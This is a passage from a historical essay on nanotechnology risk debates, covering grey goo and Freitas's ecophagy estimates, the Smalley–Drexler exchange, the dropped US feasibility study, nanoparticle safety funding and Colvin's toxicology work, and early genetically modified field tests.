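The essay came out at an awkward time for chemists and materials scientists, just after the Clinton administration had proposed the National Nanotechnology Initiative. The programme, which began in 2001, was meant to coordinate and increase federal research on very small structures. Most of the researchers who stood to benefit worked on materials such as new coatings, catalysts and carbon tubes, but the word "nanotechnology" was now also associated with a story about the end of the world.

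### How fast could grey goo spread?

Joy's essay prompted some technical work on the danger. Robert Freitas, a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, wrote that recent discussions had made a proper analysis necessary and that nobody had yet attempted one. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (Freitas, 2000), dated the same month as the essay, roughly estimates how quickly self-copying machines could consume the living world.

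Freitas first considered the fastest plausible case. A minimal machine might contain 70 million atoms and copy itself in about 100 seconds. He assumed that machines built mostly from diamond-like carbon could not outgrow the supply of carbon in living things, around 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. If nothing else slowed them down, the descendants of a single machine would use up that carbon in 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours.

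Several things would slow self-replicating machines down. If they drifted on the wind from one release point, they would need about a month to reach the whole Earth. An attacker could cut this to six hours by releasing them at 10,000 evenly spaced sites, but an accident in one laboratory would have only one release point. The machines might also run short of sulphur. The designs Freitas examined were 4 to 8 percent sulphur by weight, while the human body contains only about 0.2 percent. Collecting enough could make each copy take up to 41 times as long, although a better design might need less sulphur.

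Heat is a more basic limit. Freitas took Drexler's estimate that turning raw material into such machinery would release about 100 megajoules per kilogram. The world's biomass is about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, so converting all of it would release 5 × 10²³ joules. The Earth can lose that heat only by radiating it into space, and in Freitas's simple model a planet 4°C warmer radiates about 10¹⁶ watts more. At that rate, losing the heat would take 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or roughly 20 months. A faster swarm would heat the planet more. On the same figures, one that finished in about two weeks would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water.

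Freitas concluded that careful monitoring would detect grey goo early enough for people to deploy defences. He also thought that machines able to eat the biosphere would take long, deliberate effort to design and were very unlikely to arise by accident.

Readers soon found weaknesses in Freitas's paper. In *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, McCluskey (2000) objected that Freitas assumed all the waste heat would be produced in a way that held the swarm back. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Yudkowsky (2000) endorsed another reader's complaint that the proposed defences were far more sophisticated than the threat. A system able to check every cell on the planet would be one of the last things nanotechnologists learned to build, and grey goo might come much sooner.

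The heat calculation seems more reliable than the conclusion about defence, but it depends heavily on the energy figure. Freitas acknowledged that Drexler thought 0.1 megajoules per kilogram was possible in theory, which would shorten the 20 months to about 14 hours, though nobody had a design that efficient. Heat would also do little to restrain a small swarm. In one of Freitas's examples, it becomes the limiting factor only after the swarm weighs 50 million tonnes.

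Still, Freitas had turned a frightening image into an expert concern, with quantities that others could check and dispute. This supports the attention hypothesis only weakly, because the alarm produced an analysis by one researcher who already believed in the technology, and no government programme took up the subject.

### Smalley's claim that assemblers were impossible

The best-known scientific critic of assemblers was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, hollow molecules of carbon. Smalley was also a leading advocate of the federal initiative. He later told Drexler, the author of *Engines of Creation*, that reading the book in 1991 had started his own work in nanotechnology.

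In *Scientific American* in September 2001, Smalley argued that assemblers could not work for two reasons. A chemical reaction involves several atoms in a very small space, and a machine that controlled each of them would need several "fingers" there at once. The fingers would be too fat to fit, since they are also made of atoms. They would also be too sticky, since an atom might bond to a finger and not come off.

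The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, says that Smalley made this argument because he feared Joy's essay would threaten government funding. That is an opponent's account of his motives, but Smalley's own words partly support it. Drexler quotes him as calling the danger a "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" that should not scare people away from nanotechnology, and saying that the federal initiative should go forward. Even if Smalley was worried about funding, his chemical argument could still have been correct.

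Drexler challenged Smalley in an open letter in April 2003. That December, the trade magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* published the letter and three replies as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). Drexler said that he had never proposed fingers that hold individual atoms. Enzymes and ribosomes (which build proteins in cells) bring whole molecules together without such fingers, and he said his machines would do the same.

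Smalley accepted that enzymes do precise chemistry, but pointed out that they work in water. Biology has never made a crystal of silicon, or steel, or most other materials that modern technology depends on. He asked what chemistry Drexler's machines would use if they worked without water.

Drexler answered that his proposed machines would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and mechanical arms would bring reactive molecules together in a chosen position, which would prevent most unwanted reactions because the wrong molecules would never meet. If a particular reaction failed, an engineer could change the angle or the neighbouring atoms, or build something else. He referred readers to *Nanosystems*, his 1992 technical book.

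Smalley was not convinced. He said that pushing two molecules together usually produces a reaction, but seldom the one you want, because all the atoms involved have to move in the right way at once. An enzyme guides them by surrounding them with a large, carefully shaped group of other atoms, which a simple arm cannot do. He suspected that Drexler's method could reliably make only "a very, very short list" of products.

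This objection was stronger than the one about fingers, and Drexler could not refute it with calculations alone. But Smalley had not shown that the list was too short to be useful, and he had moved from claiming that a machine was physically impossible to claiming that nobody had explained how to build it. An experiment could have tested whether particular reactions worked, but neither man proposed a specific one in the exchange.

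Smalley ended by describing a recent talk he had given to about 700 students near Houston. He had read 30 of their essays on why they were "nanogeeks", and he reported that nearly half assumed self-copying robots were possible and most were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler, and he asked other chemists to join him in telling children that no such monster would exist.

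Thirty essays already picked as the best are weak evidence about children in general. The students had also chosen, or at least agreed, to write about their enthusiasm for nanotechnology, so fear had evidently not put them off entirely. But the accusation shows that Smalley held Drexler responsible for the fear as well as for the chemistry, and wanted the profession to respond to both.

### The study that Congress dropped

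Congress was then writing the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which put the existing federal initiative into law (National Academies, 2016). The version the House of Representatives passed in May 2003 provided for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. If it was, the study would also have included a timeline and a research agenda, according to Adam Keiper in The New Atlantis, a journal on technology and society.

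By November the wording had changed. The law, as recorded in the U.S. Code, requires a study of "the technical feasibility of molecular self-assembly". Self-assembly means that molecules arrange themselves into an ordered structure, as water does when it freezes. Scientists had been using it for years. According to the blog Nanobot (2003), two analysts at the consultancy Cientifica mocked Congress for asking whether something scientists already did was possible, and assumed that the drafters had misunderstood the subject.

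The change was deliberate. In autumn 2003 the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, told Senator John McCain's staff that the House bill contained a troublesome section about "molecular manufacturing" and "self-replicating nanoscale machines". The Alliance wanted the government to concentrate on technologies likely to reach the market within about 15 years. Nathan Tinker, an Alliance executive, gave this account in a Semiconductor Digest column, *Nano re-created in business's image; is this the best of all futures* (2004). He doubted that the study, which might have cost $5 million, would produce more than a collection of Drexler's writings and some conference papers.

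His argument was about money and did not mention grey goo. Mark Modzelewski, the Alliance's president, cared more about respectability. The Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* quotes him as saying that scientists and Congress had no interest in "playing with Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". (MNT is molecular nanotechnology, another name for Drexler's proposal.) In emails to one of Drexler's allies, Modzelewski compared the ally's claims to a drunk's hallucinations of insects under his skin.

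The evidence that grey goo stopped the study is therefore indirect. Industry lobbyists wanted public money for products they could sell soon, so they had reason to oppose the study regardless of grey goo. Grey goo probably made their job easier, because the House bill mentioned self-replication and legislators could avoid an embarrassing subject by changing a few words. Dropping the study saved relatively little money, since Keiper expected federal spending on nanotechnology to pass $1 billion a year by 2008, about 200 times the cost Tinker gave for the study.

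### Drexler withdraws the scenario

In June 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" in the journal *Nanotechnology*. They argued that molecular manufacturing does not need free-moving machines that copy themselves. A factory the size of a desktop printer could hold many simple arms in fixed positions, each doing one job. An arm taken out of the factory would be as inert as a light bulb taken out of its socket, according to the press release *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004).

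Such a factory could still build the parts for another factory, so production could grow exponentially. But the factory could not move, and it would need purified chemicals not found in a field or forest. Building a runaway replicator would take a long, difficult project with no commercial purpose. Phoenix and Drexler did not think this made the technology safe. They were more worried that a government might use the factories to make enormous quantities of non-replicating weapons.

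The paper answered the accidental version of grey goo fairly well, but not the malicious one. It also came late. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, says that studies of molecular manufacturing had begun to discard small self-copying machines more than ten years earlier, and *Nanosystems* described factories in 1992. By the time the paper appeared, Joy's essay and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* had reached the public, most of whom had never heard of *Nanosystems*.

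Drexler now called grey goo an "obsolete distraction". He wrote that the fear had hampered public debate, drawn attention away from serious issues such as military competition, and led researchers in other parts of nanotechnology to protect themselves with "false scientific denials" of his original ideas. He still thought it would have been irresponsible to describe the benefits without the risks, but he regretted the catchy name and thought "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have attracted less interest. He also wished he had described factories from the start.

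Drexler is a rare example of someone who issued a sensational warning and concluded that it had done harm. He had an interest in that conclusion, because it explained his field's troubles without faulting its science, but his account of the mechanism is still plausible. Once the public imagined swarms, chemists who wanted to calm people had an incentive to say that swarms were impossible, and the simplest way to do that was to reject every kind of molecular manufacturing.

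### The experiments that the National Research Council wanted

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, ended up doing part of the deleted study. The law required the council to study whether self-assembly was feasible, and its committee quickly found that it was. The committee then chose on its own to consider the broader question of whether factories could build complex products with molecular precision. *A Matter of Size* (2006) reports the committee's findings.

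The report explains why self-assembly cannot do what Drexler wanted. Molecules that assemble themselves have no way to correct mistakes, and the chance of a serious mistake grows with the number of parts. If each part has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, about 37 percent of products with a million parts would be perfect, but only about one in 22,000 with ten million parts. A practical factory would need to sort its components and check its work, as living cells do.

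The committee found some encouraging experiments. Researchers had used the fine tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope, which can image and move single atoms, to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction. Others had placed single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal. These results were evidence against any claim that machines can never control chemistry at this scale. But the methods were extremely slow, and the committee saw a wide gap between them and a factory that could make a computer.

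In Drexler's summary, the report found that his analysis rested on accepted science but that theory had gone as far as it could, that only experiments could answer the important questions, and that research in that direction deserved support. Keiper quoted this summary in a later piece for The New Atlantis and considered it fair. Around the end of 2009, he wrote that no federal nanotechnology money had gone to Drexler's kind of research, including the basic experiments that the Council had called for.

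Richard Jones, a physicist who wrote *Soft Machines*, thought Keiper's history was too neat. He replied that scientists had done a lot of work on moving atoms and driving reactions with microscope tips, and that the federal initiative had no doubt paid for some of it. The disagreement is partly about labels, since a grant to study reactions at a microscope tip might well have advanced molecular manufacturing without anyone describing it that way, and after 2003 applicants had good reason to avoid the term.

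Experts still examined Drexler's ideas despite the change in the law, which probably delayed their work by a year or two and deprived them of an official research agenda. The failure to fund experiments after 2006 seems more important, and it is harder to blame on lobbyists, since the Council had by then given agencies a respectable reason to fund such work.

### Did the publicity keep the field small?

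Muehlhauser suggests that early publicity, disdain for neighbouring sciences and boundary work held back molecular nanotechnology as they did cryonics, with chemists in the role of cryobiologists. The record supports each part of this, with some qualifications. Drexler published a technical paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 1981, five years before *Engines of Creation*, so the publicity did not come first. But his detailed engineering analysis appeared only in 1992, six years after the book had established the popular image. The remark about "unruly herds" was unlikely to please chemists, who had spent two centuries learning to control them. As for boundary work, Smalley asked chemists to help him reassure children, and Modzelewski treated Drexler's supporters as lunatics. However, no campaign against nanotechnology as organised as the cryobiologists' campaign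 against cryonics has come to light.

Muehlhauser's doubts about the publicity explanation deserve as much weight as the explanation itself. The field may have stayed small because its technical claims were weak. The publicity explanation is more appealing partly because it gives people someone to blame.

Jones gives two reasons to take it seriously. First, Drexler drew on biology for his early ideas but, Jones argues, took the wrong lesson from it. Physics in water at the scale of a few nanometres is very different from the physics of ordinary machinery, and living cells use principles that have no counterpart in a factory of gears and conveyors. Second, Jones reports that chemistry with microscope tips proved harder and less useful than people had expected.

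Jones also estimated that only a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology research took place in the United States, and said that the American quarrel was irrelevant in China, Korea and Japan, where researchers simply followed the technology. This comes close to a natural experiment. If the quarrel was the main obstacle, someone in those countries should have made much faster progress towards assemblers, but Jones described no such progress. The comparison is imperfect, because scientists in Asia could read Smalley's article too and governments often copy each other's research priorities, but it still suggests that exclusion in Washington was not the main reason why nobody had built an assembler.

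Critics never found a decisive error in *Nanosystems*. The economist Robin Hanson, who criticises Drexler on other grounds in *My Critique Of Drexler* on Overcoming Bias, thinks little in the book is likely to be very wrong. Drexler and his sceptics could both be partly right, since a design can be physically possible and still be too difficult to build for a century. If so, the field would have stayed small with almost any publicity, but better relations with chemists might have brought it a few laboratories and a fairer hearing.

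Keiper raises the more awkward possibility that Drexler's publicity won the funding for all of nanotechnology. He argues that politicians approved billions of dollars because they believed in the grand vision, not because they were excited about stain-resistant trousers. On 20 November 2003, the day the House passed the final bill without the feasibility study, Representative Michael Burgess of Texas spoke of moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication".

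The federal initiative began in 2001, so floor speeches from 2003 cannot explain why it started, and Jones thinks Keiper's account exaggerates Drexler's influence on it. The speeches do show that some legislators still associated nanotechnology with self-copying machines when they voted to expand the programme. Drexler's promises probably did more for the budget than his warnings, though the money went to other people. Similarly, on a smaller scale, Smalley was drawn into the field by a book that later embarrassed him.

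The warning did the most damage to safety research on molecular manufacturing itself. Anyone who accepted Smalley's argument that self-copying machines were impossible had no reason to study their hazards. In 2004 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, decided that such machines were too distant to concern regulators. The quantitative work on runaway replication therefore came mostly from people such as Freitas, Phoenix and Drexler, whose enthusiasm for the technology made them easier to ignore. Officials could instead study the toxicity of existing nanoparticles, and would soon have money to do it. According to a review on the website Fourmilab, Drexler in his later book *Radical Abundance* leaves the word "nanotechnology", which he had popularised, to the federally funded researchers and calls his own proposal "atomically precise manufacturing".

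## Nanoparticle safety: how fear of a backlash both funded and obstructed research

Governments eventually spent hundreds of millions of dollars on nanomaterial safety research, which studies what very small manufactured particles and fibres do to people and the environment. US budgets call it environmental, health and safety (EHS) research. The money did not go to grey goo, the danger in the headlines, but to a less dramatic hazard that was much easier to study, since companies were already putting such particles into sunscreens.

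### Why a particle's size and coating matter

Breaking a solid into smaller pieces gives it more surface, which is where chemical reactions with living tissue happen. A gram of powder made of 10-nanometre grains has about 100,000 times the surface area of a gram made of one-millimetre grains. Small particles can also reach parts of the body that larger ones cannot. Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice University, told the House Science Committee in 2003 that a silver bracelet does its wearer no harm, but people who swallow too much nanoscale silver as a health remedy turn blue.

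Coatings also affect toxicity, as Colvin's group found in 2004 with C60, a ball of 60 carbon atoms. It is the best known of the fullerenes, which Smalley had helped to discover. The group exposed two kinds of human cell to four versions of C60 that could be mixed with water. Plain C60, which forms clumps in water, was much more toxic than a version with 24 hydroxyl groups (an oxygen and a hydrogen atom each) attached. The lethal dose varied about ten-million-fold across the four versions. The researchers suggested that fullerenes in water produce a reactive form of oxygen that damages cell membranes.

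If coating fullerenes made them less toxic, as tests on cells suggested, a chemist could coat them for safety or leave them bare to kill bacteria or tumour cells. But cell tests are a poor substitute for animal tests, and *Comparative pulmonary toxicity assessments of C60 water suspensions in rats* (Sayes, Marchione et al., 2007) reported few differences between the bare and coated versions when they were tested in rats' lungs.

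### The centre that colleagues tried to silence

In 2001 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US agency that funds basic research, paid for the Center for Biological and Environmental Nanotechnology at Rice. The center's main purpose was to find applications, such as membranes that filter polluted water and gold particles that treat cancer. Colvin became its director, and its other leaders included Mark Wiesner, an environmental engineer. Smalley, Drexler's critic, helped create it.

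According to an anthropologist who did fieldwork at the centre from 2003 to 2008, it soon came under pressure from environmental groups and some companies that wanted to know whether the new materials were safe, and from many nanotechnologists who wanted it to stop asking. Everyone talked about the "implications" of nanotechnology, but toxicologists meant harm to people and wildlife, while many chemists meant harm to nanotechnology itself. These chemists thought that if scientists discussed dangers in public, voters would turn against the field and the government would stop funding it. Novels, films and alarming press coverage had made this seem likely.

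Fellow scientists, advisers, funders and university leaders tried hard to stop Colvin and Wiesner from speaking about the need for risk research and to keep them out of meetings. Some of them met with Rice's administration to discuss how to restrain the two researchers. Colvin remembered her former thesis adviser taking her aside to ask whether she realised what she was doing. Critics at NSF, including the official managing her grant, said that toxicology was a job for regulatory agencies, not basic science.

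The centre replied that a backlash would come from ignoring the risks. Both sides feared public anger but drew opposite conclusions.

Colvin's colleagues objected because people might believe her, which differs from what the discredit hypothesis predicts. Nobody seems to have thought that she was a crank or that particle toxicity was science fiction. She had trained with a leading nanotechnologist and held a patent on light-emitting diodes.

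Most of this account comes from Colvin and others at the centre, which also helped pay for the fieldwork. The critics might have described the same meetings as ordinary arguments about how to spend research money. But the subject had little federal support. By a later count, the National Nanotechnology Initiative spent only 0.5 percent of its money between 2000 and 2004 on the implications of engineered nanoparticles, and most of that went to the Rice centre.

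### "Wow", "yuck" and the hearing of April 2003

Colvin made her argument to the House Science Committee on 9 April 2003, while it was considering the nanotechnology bill. Semiconductor Digest (2003) called the hearing the first in Congress on nanotechnology's potential impact on society.

She began with *Prey*, Michael Crichton's recent novel about swarms of tiny robots that reproduce and hunt living creatures. She told the committee that the story was "science fiction, not science fact", but that the public relations disaster it could cause frightened her as much as the robots might frighten other people. In Times Higher Education's *The 'grey-goo' gang takes on humanity's little helpers*, she also dismissed self-replicating machines because nobody had demonstrated one in a laboratory. She was using *Prey* to draw attention to a different danger, which she thought nobody had measured.

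Colvin's main argument came from genetically modified food. She said a new technology starts with a high "wow index", as people hear what it could do for them, and its "yuck index" then rises as they hear about its problems. In her telling, modified crops had gone from "wow" to "yuck" to "bankrupt" although their opponents had no sound evidence of harm, and the industry had produced and shared too little safety data to answer them. The Human Genome Project had set aside 3 to 5 percent of its budget to study ethical, legal and social questions, and had met little opposition. Colvin asked Congress to similarly set aside 5 percent of nanotechnology funding for social, ethical and environmental studies.

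The comparison was persuasive but weak. It used two cases whose outcomes were already known, and they differed in more than the size of their ethics budgets. People may object less to a map of human genes than to an unfamiliar ingredient in their food. "Bankrupt" was also an exaggeration, since farmers were planting more modified crops each year.

Colvin had better evidence that the government was neglecting the risks. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was spending $5 million a year on nanotechnology, mostly to find environmental uses for it, and had only just set aside $500,000 to study environmental harm. The EPA received more than a hundred proposals for research on uses but only a handful for research on harm, for which it offered much smaller awards. She guessed that less than 1 percent of the nearly $1 billion due to be spent on nanotechnology that year would go to studying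 its social, ethical and environmental effects.

Mike Roco, who directed the federal initiative, gave reporters much larger figures after the hearing. According to Semiconductor Digest, he said the programme was spending $35 million in 2003 on social and educational implications and $55 million on research related to nanotechnology and the environment. The figures probably differ because they use different definitions. A project to clean groundwater with nanoparticles is related to the environment, but doesn't necessarily test whether the particles poison fish. This is why Colvin had asked the committee to have an advisory panel separate the two kinds of project.

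Another witness, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, thought that existing regulations could handle nanoparticles, and warned that the people who had attacked genetically modified crops were now attacking nanotechnology. Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, asked for a review of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, but Congress later dropped the review. The political scientist Langdon Winner proposed citizen panels to discuss the technology, but Representative Dana Rohrabacher of California objected that they would give a forum to "the very nuts you are trying to overcome".

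Money for toxicology began to arrive within months. Colvin recalled that late in 2003 the EPA put all its nanotechnology money into studying implications, and that she had more or less written the call for proposals herself. About $5 million a year began to reach researchers outside her centre. If her memory is accurate, this was roughly ten times what the agency had set aside for research on environmental harm the year before. Her account is the most direct evidence that someone turned fear of a backlash into money for safety research. However, the agency might have acted without *Prey*, and Colvin could also cite the history of asbestos and the pesticide DDT.

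### A test on fish

Colvin then began doing toxicology herself, and found the same conflict in her own laboratory. In an early experiment she worked with Eva Oberdörster, a toxicologist in Dallas whose father had studied very small airborne particles since the 1970s. Colvin's student Christie Sayes took water containing fullerenes to Dallas, where she and Oberdörster exposed largemouth bass to the fullerenes for 48 or 96 hours. They found signs of damage to the fish's gills and brains.

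Colvin asked Oberdörster to take her name off the paper, and the two later gave different reasons. Oberdörster remembered that Colvin refused to send more fullerenes and said she had not expected any toxicity and did not want the result to get out. Colvin said the study had too little data and had tested only uncoated fullerenes, which companies did not generally sell. Oberdörster published the results in the spring of 2004, and *The New York Times* covered them. Some people confused the two women, which embarrassed Colvin, and she feared she might lose the centre.

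The scientific objection had some merit. Oberdörster, Wiesner and others discovered that the clumps of C60 had trapped some of the toxic solvent used to prepare them, so the solvent might have caused part of the damage. Another group later reported that C60 prepared this way was no longer toxic once the solvent was removed. Oberdörster switched to stirring C60 into plain water for days, which was closer to what would happen in a lake. If the study had stayed unpublished, other laboratories would have had less reason to look for the fault.

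Colvin eventually found a way of presenting toxicity that appealed to chemists. She stopped talking about "wow to yuck" and began to promote "safety by design", the idea that researchers could learn which features make a particle toxic and then build particles without them. By her account, Smalley had hated the centre's work on risk but loved this version. Many chemists had seen toxicology as checking whether the rat died, but safety by design made it a question of how a molecule's structure affects its behaviour, which is what chemists study.

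Some toxicologists were annoyed, and asked how Colvin would know that a material was safe and whether people who designed materials could be trusted to find fault with them. She answered that toxicologists also had an interest in the result, since finding a hazard kept their grants coming. Both sides had a point, but the new name did help recruit researchers who could make and describe the particles accurately, and the fullerene episode had shown why toxicologists needed them. By 2006 many journals were publishing on the subject.

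### Prince Charles and the Royal Society

In Britain, newspapers reported in 2003 that the Prince of Wales feared grey goo might overrun the world. A member of the Royal Society's working group on nanotechnology, writing in Physics World the next year, recalled "banner headlines about the impending doom". The prince denied the reports in the *Independent on Sunday* in July 2004, writing that he had never used the expression and that such robots belonged in science fiction. Times Higher Education's *Renewed calls for assessment of nanotechnology risks* (2004) included these passages.

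The prince wanted much the same thing as Colvin. He complained that only an estimated 5 percent of European Union spending on nanotechnology went to its environmental, social and ethical sides, and he said risk assessment needed to keep up with commercial development. The Royal Society welcomed the article. But according to the Physics World writer, the press now seized on the prince's mention of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects.

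Some campaigners had also moved on from grey goo. The ETC Group, which had called for a moratorium on synthetic nanoparticles, dismissed grey goo as a "red herring" and pointed out that only a handful of toxicological studies of engineered nanoparticles existed. This was a fair concern, and experts shared it. The group then added a vivid fear of its own, "green goo", meaning living things that nanotechnologists had altered.

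The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering began work on a report in 2003. At a workshop that year, many participants thought self-copying robots were probably physically impossible, while some experts wanted more research on nanoparticles and nanotubes, according to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003). The final report, the Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), covered the self-copying robot scenario, known as grey goo, in an annex and focused on the health and environmental effects of particles.

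Anthony Seaton, a physician on the working group, described its methods in Responsible Nano Forum's *A beacon or just a landmark?* (2009), a collection of views on the report five years later. The physicists could deal with grey goo from first principles. The medical risks were harder because nobody fully understood how small particles affect human cells, so the group looked for familiar materials that resembled the new ones. Carbon nanotubes are long and thin, like asbestos fibres. Round nanoparticles resemble the soot in polluted air, which harms the lungs and heart. Both comparisons suggested experiments, many of which scientists already knew how to do.

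The group asked the government to pay for those experiments, but Seaton wrote that the government set aside almost no new money. Richard Jones, the physicist who had disputed Keiper's history of nanotechnology, agreed that the government had missed a chance to make a fairly small, focused investment. Seaton was less troubled than some of his colleagues. He thought any committee on a single hazard will ask for money to study it, and that a medical funder could reasonably give theoretical risks from nanoparticles a lower priority than pandemics or brain disease.

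Seaton and other specialists in asbestos and air pollution, who already held grants, did some of the research anyway, as a loose group without specific funding. Within five years they had addressed one of the most urgent questions by showing that some carbon nanotubes have asbestos-like properties. Seaton also said that the report made scientists who handled nanotubes more careful and helped persuade the European Union to fund several research programmes.

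Regulators and companies followed the report's advice unevenly. It had recommended banning the use of free nanoparticles to clean up groundwater until scientists knew more about their environmental effects. Andrew Maynard, who had led US government research on nanotechnology and workplace health, noted in the same collection that people had since released them at 45 sites around the world. Still, he could not imagine so much safety work happening without the report.

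Seaton believed the report had prevented a fight like the one over genetically modified crops, since the grey goo headlines and calls for a moratorium had already started to divide people. Committee members are likely to think well of their committee's influence, but the headlines probably did help the report get attention. Its recommendations owed much more to what doctors had learned from asbestos.

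### How much the United States spent

The United States provided far more money. According to the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Fact Sheet* (2010), federal spending on nanomaterial safety was $35 million in fiscal year 2005, and the government requested $117 million for 2011. Spending from 2005 to 2009 totaled $254 million, or about $51 million a year. The initiative's *NNI Budget*, from the time of the 2013 budget, puts the total since 2005 at nearly $650 million. If that includes the 2013 request, spending averaged just under $100 million a year from 2010 to 2013.

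The more recent figures come from the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026).

| Fiscal year | Budget category | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Environmental, health and safety | 35 |
| 2005–2009, yearly average | Environmental, health and safety | about 51 |
| 2010–2013, yearly average | Environmental, health and safety | just under 100 |
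| 2011, requested | Environmental, health and safety | 117 |
| 2024 | Responsible development | 53.9 |
| 2025, estimated | Responsible development | 49.1 |
| 2026, proposed | Responsible development | 15.5 |

The table's categories differ, so its figures are not a single trend. The older category counted only research whose main purpose was to understand safety, so it excluded work such as medical projects that tested toxicity along the way. "Responsible development" is broader and can include ethical and social questions. Spending on toxicology alone may therefore have fallen more than the table shows, and adjusting for inflation makes the drop larger.

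At its height, safety research received a little over 5 percent of the $1.8 billion nanotechnology budget, about the share that Colvin had requested for safety, ethics and social studies together. In 2024 the newer category received 2.4 percent. The proposal for 2026 would cut the category's funding by about two-thirds in a year and the whole programme's by about a third, reducing the category's share to 1.1 percent. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which studies dangers to workers, spent $10.5 million on nanotechnology in 2024 and would receive nothing for it under the proposal.

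The money paid for practical work. In 2009 the EPA and NSF set up research centres at Duke University, where Wiesner had moved, and at the University of California, Los Angeles. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Progress and Plans for NNI Agencies' Environmental, Health, and Safety (EHS) Investments* describes later projects. In one, a group of laboratories studied the biological effects of 26 engineered materials in three years. In another, government scientists cut, washed and scratched products containing nanoscale silver and found that bits of plastic came off, but no free silver particles.

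This record gives the attention hypothesis some support, because the money lasted for about twenty years, long after grey goo had left the news. But the British government provided almost no new money, even though a prince was on the front pages and a respected report recommended funding, so headlines alone did not determine budgets. The United States already had a large nanotechnology programme from which officials could take a few percent, and people such as Colvin who worked inside it and knew whom to ask. The scare probably gave them a useful argument. Without it, toxicologists who knew about asbestos would still have raised the question of safety, though perhaps more slowly and with less money.

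### Nanophobia-phobia

The people who feared a backlash may have been wrong about the public. Arie Rip, a philosopher of science at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, made this case in *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006). Rip uses "folk theory" to mean a general belief that people base on some experience and act on without checking it systematically. One of his examples was Colvin's "wow to yuck". Rip thought it misrepresented what had happened to genetically modified crops and relied on the mistaken assumption that the public was fickle.

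Rip also thought that nanotechnologists saw much more fear in the public than researchers found when they measured it. He called their condition "nanophobia-phobia", a fear of other people's fear. Jones summarises the argument in *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists*, on his blog Soft Machines, and considers the dread of a film of *Prey* Rip's most telling example. Many insiders were sure that the film would cause a major backlash. In August 2004, *The future of nanotechnology* in Physics World said the film was expected soon, but it had still not appeared when Rip wrote two years later.

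If Rip is right, grey goo had much of its effect on safety research through scientists and officials who did not believe in it but assumed that everyone else did. That assumption led some of them to press Colvin to keep quiet and helped her persuade others to fund toxicology. Neither group needed evidence that the public was afraid before acting.

Surveys can show that people are calm, but not how they would react to an accident. Most people had hardly heard of nanotechnology, so their opinions might have changed quickly if nanotubes had made factory workers ill. As of 2009, Maynard and Seaton knew of no one harmed by engineered nanomaterials. The most likely trigger for a backlash therefore never occurred, and nobody can tell whether the public was as steady as Rip believed.

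## Genetically modified crops: more risk studies, less trust in their authors

The nanotechnologists who feared a public backlash were mostly thinking of genetically modified crops. These crops were made with the gene-splicing methods that biologists had debated at Asilomar, but they posed a different safety problem. Roy Curtiss could weaken a laboratory bacterium so that it died outdoors, but a crop has to thrive outdoors, among wild plants and insects, and people will eat it. Much of the safety research therefore had to take place in open fields, where opponents could pull up the plants.

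### Frost bacteria and "Frankenfood"

The first big fight over a field test was about bacteria. Some strains of *Pseudomonas* that live on leaves make a protein around which ice crystals form. Steven Lindow, a plant pathologist at the University of California, Berkeley, removed the gene for this protein. He hoped the altered "ice-minus" bacteria would crowd out the natural ones and give crops a few degrees of protection from frost. Advanced Genetic Sciences, a company in Oakland, developed a similar product called Frostban, and the EPA (1985) announced permits to test it on a small scale.

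Jeremy Rifkin, who had already criticized gene splicing in the 1970s, went to court to stop the tests. He called every release of a genetically altered organism "hit-or-miss ecological roulette", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Public Fears Factored Into Gene-Altered Bacteria Tests*. The company helped his case by testing the bacteria outdoors at its headquarters without permission, and the EPA fined it $13,000 for doing so.

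The first test finally went ahead on 24 April 1987, at a strawberry plot in Brentwood, California, where vandals had uprooted plants a few hours earlier (Baskin 1987, *Testing The Future*). State officials made the scientist who sprayed the bacteria wear a white "moonsuit" and a respirator, which Baskin called "a bit of admitted over-drama". The Scientist's *Release also frees scientist* reported hundreds of journalists and protesters, but Baskin, who was there, described about 60 journalists and one protester. Five days later, Lindow planted potatoes coated with ice-minus near the Oregon border. Trespassers pulled up around half of them, and Modern Farmer's *The First GMO Field Tests* (2014) reports that vandals slashed the tyres of the van from which the scientists were guarding the replanted field.

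The alarm did lead to measurements. An EPA crew ran about 60 air pumps around the strawberries, and researchers took samples for six weeks to learn how far the bacteria drifted and how long they survived. They found no problems. Monsanto, partly to satisfy critics, developed a bacterium that turned blue in a lab dish so that scientists could track altered microbes outdoors.

But most of this effort went into bacteria that almost everyone considered harmless, and Lindow complained that it took time away from other work. The rules also depended more on how a microbe was made than on what it did. While lawsuits held up the gene-spliced strains, Lindow and the company field-tested frost-fighting bacteria they had made by cruder, largely unregulated methods. Another company, Mycogen, killed its gene-spliced bacteria before spraying them. Baskin quotes its president calling this "a technical solution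 to what is basically a social problem".

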